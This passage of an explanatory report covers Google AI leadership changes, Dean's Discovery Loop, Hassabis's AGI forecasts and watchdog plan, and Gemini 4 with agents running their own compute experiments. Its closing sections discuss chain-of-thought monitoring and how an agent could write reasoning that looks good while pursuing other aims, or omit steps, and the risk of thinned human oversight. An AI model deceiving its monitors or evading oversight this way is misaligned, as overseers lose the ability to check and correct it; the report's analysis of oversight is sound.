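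But gaps in a paper's references are normally a matter for its peer reviewers, who accepted this one for a conference in March 2021. The gaps also don't explain why Google wanted its employees' names removed. Dean apologised to staff in February 2021 for not handling Gebru's departure more sensitively, but he did not withdraw his criticism of the paper.

### Discovery Loop

Dean left Google to start Discovery Loop with three colleagues: Ghemawat, the Google Brain co-founder Quoc Le, and Oriol Vinyals, a research vice president at Google DeepMind. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Dean wrote in his launch thread that the mission was to automate machine learning, science and engineering. Jacobs and Dean reproduced the thread on the website of the investor Radical Ventures.

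Discovery Loop's method is to "automate the experimental loop", which its website describes as proposing an experiment, implementing and running it, examining the results, and using them to refine the next attempt. In machine learning, an agent might propose a new way to mix training data, write the code, train a small model on the mixture, measure its errors and choose another mixture. Scientists already work this way, one experiment after another, but the company wants AI systems to run thousands of loops at once.

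It is starting with machine learning research and will be the first to use its own models and software, so each improvement to them should make later experiments faster. It then hopes to work on problems such as developing better medicines and cheaper solar energy. It believes the approach can handle any loop "with measurable outcomes". That is an important limit, because many scientific questions have no score that a machine can compute quickly, and a drug still has to go through trials.

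Dean (2026) wrote in *Our Seed Round* that the company had 43 people and $1.2 billion by 2 December 2026. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. The individual investors include Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, and Yann LeCun, who has long played them down. Alphabet also invested, but Dean did not give the size of its stake. GeekWire reported that Google is also supplying computing power for at least the first year.

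Dean told the New York Times that being outside a public company lets the team make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Dean's new company still has venture investors who will want a return, and for now it depends on Google for computing power.

Agents at Discovery Loop have run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on its models and infrastructure. Dean wrote that, by various metrics he did not name, the team had at least ten times the productivity per person that its members had seen elsewhere. He gave no figure for how much the models had improved.

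The plan suggests that Dean now expects automated AI research to work within a few years at most, and well enough for a small team to compete with much larger ones, though he has given no such forecast. This fits his estimate that automation could speed up the search for ideas by a factor of 100. His decision to begin with machine learning also makes most sense if he expects the gains to compound. The plan does not show that he expects AGI soon, because a system could be excellent at experiments with a clear score and poor at much else.

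His account of human control has also become vaguer. He told Patel that a person would decide which changes entered the core code. In December 2026 he wrote that the company's infrastructure "allows us to automatically improve our systems", but he did not say whether anyone approves the changes first.

### Hassabis as Chief Scientist of Alphabet

Dean's post at Google was a working engineer's job, while Hassabis's at Alphabet is strategic and partly scientific. In the announcement reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable (2026), Hassabis wrote that he would work on accelerating scientific breakthroughs. He also works with Pichai on global questions about AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), and planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs. The analyst Holger Mueller told SiliconANGLE that Alphabet's most disruptive innovations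 may now come from its side ventures and investments, because its scientific leaders are moving there.

Unlike Dean, Hassabis often talks about AGI and gives dates. In October 2026 he expected it within two to three years (late 2028 to late 2029). "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in a Wall Street Journal profile, as reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He had said five to ten years in March 2025 and three to five earlier in 2026, so the far end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in about a year and a half. He gave no probability with the latest range.

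He defines AGI much as Legg defines full AGI, and he now expects it a few years sooner than Legg did in December 2025.

Hassabis also proposes an "Einstein Test". Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, so the system would start with some of the main ideas but still have to find the right mathematics and the field equations. The test would be hard to run, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers normally use, and any later physics that slipped in would spoil the result. It also covers only the exceptional abilities in Hassabis's definition, so a system could pass it and still fail at everyday tasks. Legg's search for weak points should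 catch those failures.

On risk, Hassabis worries most about competition. In a June 2026 talk, he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). To deal with this, he called for an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published the following month while he was still running Google DeepMind. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices brokers under government supervision. The DeepMind Institute later republished the essay.

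The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model above them would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Labs would at first volunteer such models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyber attacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and might be updated every quarter. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough.

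Industry would provide most of the watchdog's funding. Hassabis wanted independent experts to hold a majority on its board so that the labs could not control it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped it would be running before the end of 2026. He called current cyber risks "warning shots" and said that within 18 months, openly available models could have the same cyber abilities, as well as far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones, and be beyond any government's control.

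His remark in the October profile that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" seems to conflict with this plan, but the two are compatible if he is objecting to fixed rules, since the plan starts with voluntary tests that experts can keep changing. The larger problem is timing. Hassabis names control of self-improving systems as a coming danger, but the body would test a model shortly before its release, when a lab could already have been using it for months to build the next one. Only the slowdown power would cover that work, and he does not explain what would trigger it or how the body would enforce it.

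The heads of the other two leading American labs also published plans. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the government's role. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with its own power to block unsafe models.

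## Koray Kavukcuoglu: from chief technology officer to head of Google DeepMind

Koray Kavukcuoglu studied aerospace engineering in Ankara and worked for about four years at Roketsan, a Turkish defence company, before he switched to computer science, according to T-VINE's *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind*. He earned his doctorate at New York University under Yann LeCun and later founded DeepMind's deep learning team.

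That team's first famous system was the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, without being given the rules. For each possible move, a neural network estimated how many more points the program could expect to win, and the program usually chose the move with the highest estimate. It then corrected the estimate using the points it actually won. WaveNet, which followed in 2016, produced speech by predicting a sound wave one tiny slice at a time from the slices before it. Its voices were much more natural than earlier synthetic ones, and Google put a faster version into its voice assistant the next year. Kavukcuoglu later became one of the leaders of Gemini.

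### From research to products and back

Before August 2026, he held two posts that Google described almost as a single job. *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, Google's profile page, describes him as leading the development of the lab's generative models "and their integration into Google’s products at scale".

A Gemini model begins with a long training run on general data. According to Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, Kavukcuoglu says the lab has no finished recipe for this and builds each generation by hand, with teams already working on its successors. Further training, called post-training, then teaches the model to follow instructions, write code and use tools. Once a version has the lab's safety approval, Google sells access to developers through its AI Studio service and builds the model into the Gemini app, the Antigravity coding tool and parts of Search. Kavukcuoglu now runs the app and developer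 teams, but he has to work with Search through his post as chief AI architect.

He thinks the products also improve the research. According to T-VINE's summary of his argument, researchers can put a breakthrough in front of a huge number of people, and what those people try to do with it shows where the model needs work. In an interview with the Financial Times earlier in 2026, he stressed models that reason about a problem and choose their own tools, and said that they learn from users' increasingly demanding requests. The Gemini app, one source of such requests, had more than 950 million monthly users by August.

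This is a reasonable argument, since users bring tasks that no researcher would have thought to test. But having products can also lead a lab to focus on what it already sells. One Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals moved ahead on coding and agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves.

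### The lab he took over

The downside of that choice showed in the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google unveiled the model at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still hadn't released the model when Kavukcuoglu took over. Google shipped three smaller Flash models in the meantime. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that the best of them ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

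Three engineers at the lab blamed the delays on its failure to prioritize coding. Some company sources who spoke to Axios also blamed low morale. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said constant crunch time burns people out. Google acknowledged the weaknesses in coding and agents, and its spokesperson replied that teams were working on them and that 3.5 Pro was in testing.

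Researchers were also leaving. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper went to Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, the lab's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. Dean and Oriol Vinyals left on 5 August. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* identifies them as Gemini's co-technical leads. Kavukcuoglu was then the only Gemini co-lead still at Google.

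Employees told Nolan that people left because rivals offered a great deal of money, some engineers wanted shares in companies about to go public, and others were frustrated at being behind. Google had responded with retention bonuses, and its spokesperson said that people regularly move between technology companies. Some staff objected to what Google did with the technology. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the lab's AI safety team, resigned in June over an April contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Turner said that months of internal advocacy had achieved nothing.

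Accounts of the handover differ. Google says Hassabis chose to step back, and Semafor's report that he had spent a year passing Gemini and consumer AI to Kavukcuoglu supports this. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg wrote that people close to the lab suspected a falling-out at the top, in which Kavukcuoglu outmanoeuvred Hassabis. The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* sets out both accounts and calls Olson's informed speculation, which seems fair. One engineer told Nolan that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time, but that would fit either account.

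Kavukcuoglu can't easily blame his predecessor for the late model. If he was already running Gemini's development, as The Information and several of Cai's sources said, then the neglect of coding happened largely while he was in charge. He became chief AI architect in June 2025, the summer when the engineer says the mistakes began. Brin and Pichai also had a say in priorities, so it is unclear how much of the decision was his.

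### What he said in September

His public message since taking over has mostly been about catching up. In remarks that The Decoder reported on 2 September, he rejected the idea that Google was content to compete on value for money, saying that nothing mattered except being at the frontier and that he was certain Google would get there. He also conceded that its models were "a little bit below the frontier", according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Hill-Smith had placed them further behind a few weeks earlier.

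On 23 September he told a summit in San Francisco that Gemini 4 was close, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. The model was in an early phase of post-training, and he hoped to release it well before the end of the year. *Google revela nuevas pistas sobre cuándo llega Gemini 4* (Erard, 2026) also focused on the release date. Google had met his target by the middle of October.

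Kavukcuoglu and his interviewer, Jessica Lessin, also discussed "when autonomous systems will arrive", according to the video's description of The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*. Schock reports from the coverage that agents were already running parts of model training under human supervision, but gives no date for systems that could work without it. It is unclear whether Kavukcuoglu gave one.

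### Trust as the sign of AGI

He said more about AGI on Google DeepMind's podcast, apparently in the episode *Is Gemini our path to AGI?*, which came out in November 2026, no later than the 25th.

Kavukcuoglu came close to answering yes to the question in the title. He said the lab was moving away from separate teams for projects such as AlphaFold and nuclear fusion, and toward one general approach for both science and products. This is a large change for a lab that made its name with specialised systems.

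He also said that no test would ever show when AGI had arrived, because no benchmark captures the core of intelligence. In his view, AGI begins when people trust everyday products enough to leave decisions to them, as they do with colleagues. He admitted that models still fall short in some ways, such as drawing a flowing liquid or a collision that looks right without understanding the physics exactly.

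This explains why he regards products as part of the path to AGI and not just a way to pay for it. If trust is the measure of progress, a lab can only find out how far it has come by giving people something to use. This view also puts him at odds with Legg, whose colleagues had published a plan for testing AGI eight months earlier. Kavukcuoglu has a point about fixed benchmarks, but Legg's proposal already allows for it by adding a months-long search for weak points.

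Trust is a poor substitute for such a search. People can trust a system because it is fluent, convenient or widely used, and they already leave many decisions to software that nobody would call intelligent. They may also refuse to trust a very capable system for good reasons, such as doubts about its aims. The measure also suits a company with products to sell, because more use would count as progress toward AGI.

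It also makes a forecast hard to state, let alone check. None of Kavukcuoglu's reported statements since August 2026 includes a year for AGI or a probability that it will arrive by some date. He came closest in the Financial Times interview of 29 November, where he described being first to AGI as Google's long-term goal, according to 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*. "Long-term" there describes the company's ambition and does not imply a prediction that AGI is far off. Hassabis, by contrast, had given a range of dates the month before.

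### The Gemini 4 releases and recursive self-improvement

By the time of that interview Google had recovered much of its speed. It released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and Gemini returned to the top of some AI league tables in November, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. The names come from chemical elements:

- Argon is the most powerful, and the one Google had at first restricted over safety concerns.
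- Carbon is for hard problems that need long reasoning.
- Hydrogen is for everyday tasks where speed matters.
- Neon, released on 18 November, sits between Carbon and Hydrogen and is aimed at complex programming and business work. It costs developers $3 per million tokens (pieces of text) that they send and $15 per million that it produces.

Kavukcuoglu said that Neon had set daily usage records in Antigravity and the Gemini app, though he gave no number of users.

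He told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had contributed to both the jump in ability and the faster releases. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he considered these advances a major factor. Faisal points out that the interview never directly quotes Kavukcuoglu using the phrase "recursive self-improvement", so the term is the Financial Times's summary of what he said. Posts online soon went much further, and some declared that the lab had "cracked" self-improving AI. Faisal cites a check of eight such claims against the text of the interview, which supported only three.

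According to Faisal, AI systems now help researchers design a model's architecture, tune its settings, generate training data and find bugs. 羅 adds writing code, planning experiments and analysing test results. These lists are the journalists' explanations of RSI, not quotations from Kavukcuoglu, but they fit what he had said on the podcast. There he described agents that control part of the lab's computing power and use it for experiments on the next Gemini. The agents choose the experiments, manage the budget and carry them out, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*. The lab did not disclose how much computing power the agents control or which experiments they may run.

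He also said on the podcast that full RSI, in which AI improves itself in a continuing loop, was still far away. This is consistent with the later interview, where he credited a partial form in which people still set the direction.

Kavukcuoglu published no measure of how much RSI had helped. According to related figures that Google released and Faisal collected, AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September. These figures measure how widely the lab uses AI, but not how much it speeds up research. Writing code may not be the bottleneck, since a researcher might still spend weeks waiting for a large training run.

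Automation has to reach the slow parts of a process before it can speed up the whole by much. In an older example from 2025, the lab's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up one important part of Gemini's software by 23%, but this cut total training time by only about 1%, which implies that the part had taken up roughly 5% of the training time.

The releases are not good evidence either. Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon belong to one generation, so four launches in five weeks do not mean AI improved its successor four times. Google had other reasons to speed up, including a new push on coding and strong pressure from investors. Alphabet planned to spend nearly $205 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and worries about that spending took about half a trillion dollars off its market value in a single day in October.

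The strongest reading of the interview is also hard to reconcile with Google's October safety report on Argon, which found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Kavukcuoglu may have meant gains in a few parts of the work, or the models that followed Argon. Outsiders can't tell whether "major factor" means a 10% gain or a doubling without a comparison of development time or computing cost with AI help and without it.

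### The pledge to keep human oversight

In the same interview, Kavukcuoglu said that Google would never completely give up human oversight of this process and that the lab was wary of losing control of a rogue superintelligence. So he takes the possibility of losing control seriously, but he has not estimated how likely it is, or how likely extinction or any other catastrophe is.

The one safeguard he has described in some detail is that Google DeepMind deliberately does not reward agents during training for their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. If developers rewarded this reasoning for looking good, an agent could learn to write what they wanted to see while it pursued something else. Without that reward, the reasoning is more likely to reveal the agent's intentions, and people can check a plan in ordinary language before the agent carries it out. Rohin Shah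 and Anca Dragan defend the same approach in an essay on the DeepMind Institute site, arguing that readable reasoning lets people watch for scheming and deception.

It is a sensible precaution, but somebody has to read the text. Agents that run experiments day and night will produce far more of it than researchers can follow, so other AI systems would have to do much of the reading. Leaving the reasoning unrewarded also does not guarantee that it is complete. Training still rewards the agent for its results, and the agent may reach them by steps it never writes down.

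Two months before the interview, Bilal Chughtai had resigned from Google DeepMind with a warning about the dangers of AI. Neither Faisal nor 羅 reports any reply to him from Kavukcuoglu or the lab. A worried researcher can learn little from the pledge alone, because a lab could keep a promise never to give up oversight "completely" by having one person approve a weekly summary of what thousands of agents had done. By Faisal's account, Kavukcuoglu did not say on the podcast which approvals remained or how often people reviewed the agents' work. Dean had at least said that a person should decide which changes enter the core code.

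Kavukcuoglu also told the Financial Times that being at the frontier was "priority zero", and that he was "100 per cent certain that we'll be defining the frontier". Human review will take up a growing share of the schedule as the agents get faster. He has not said how much delay he would accept to keep that review.
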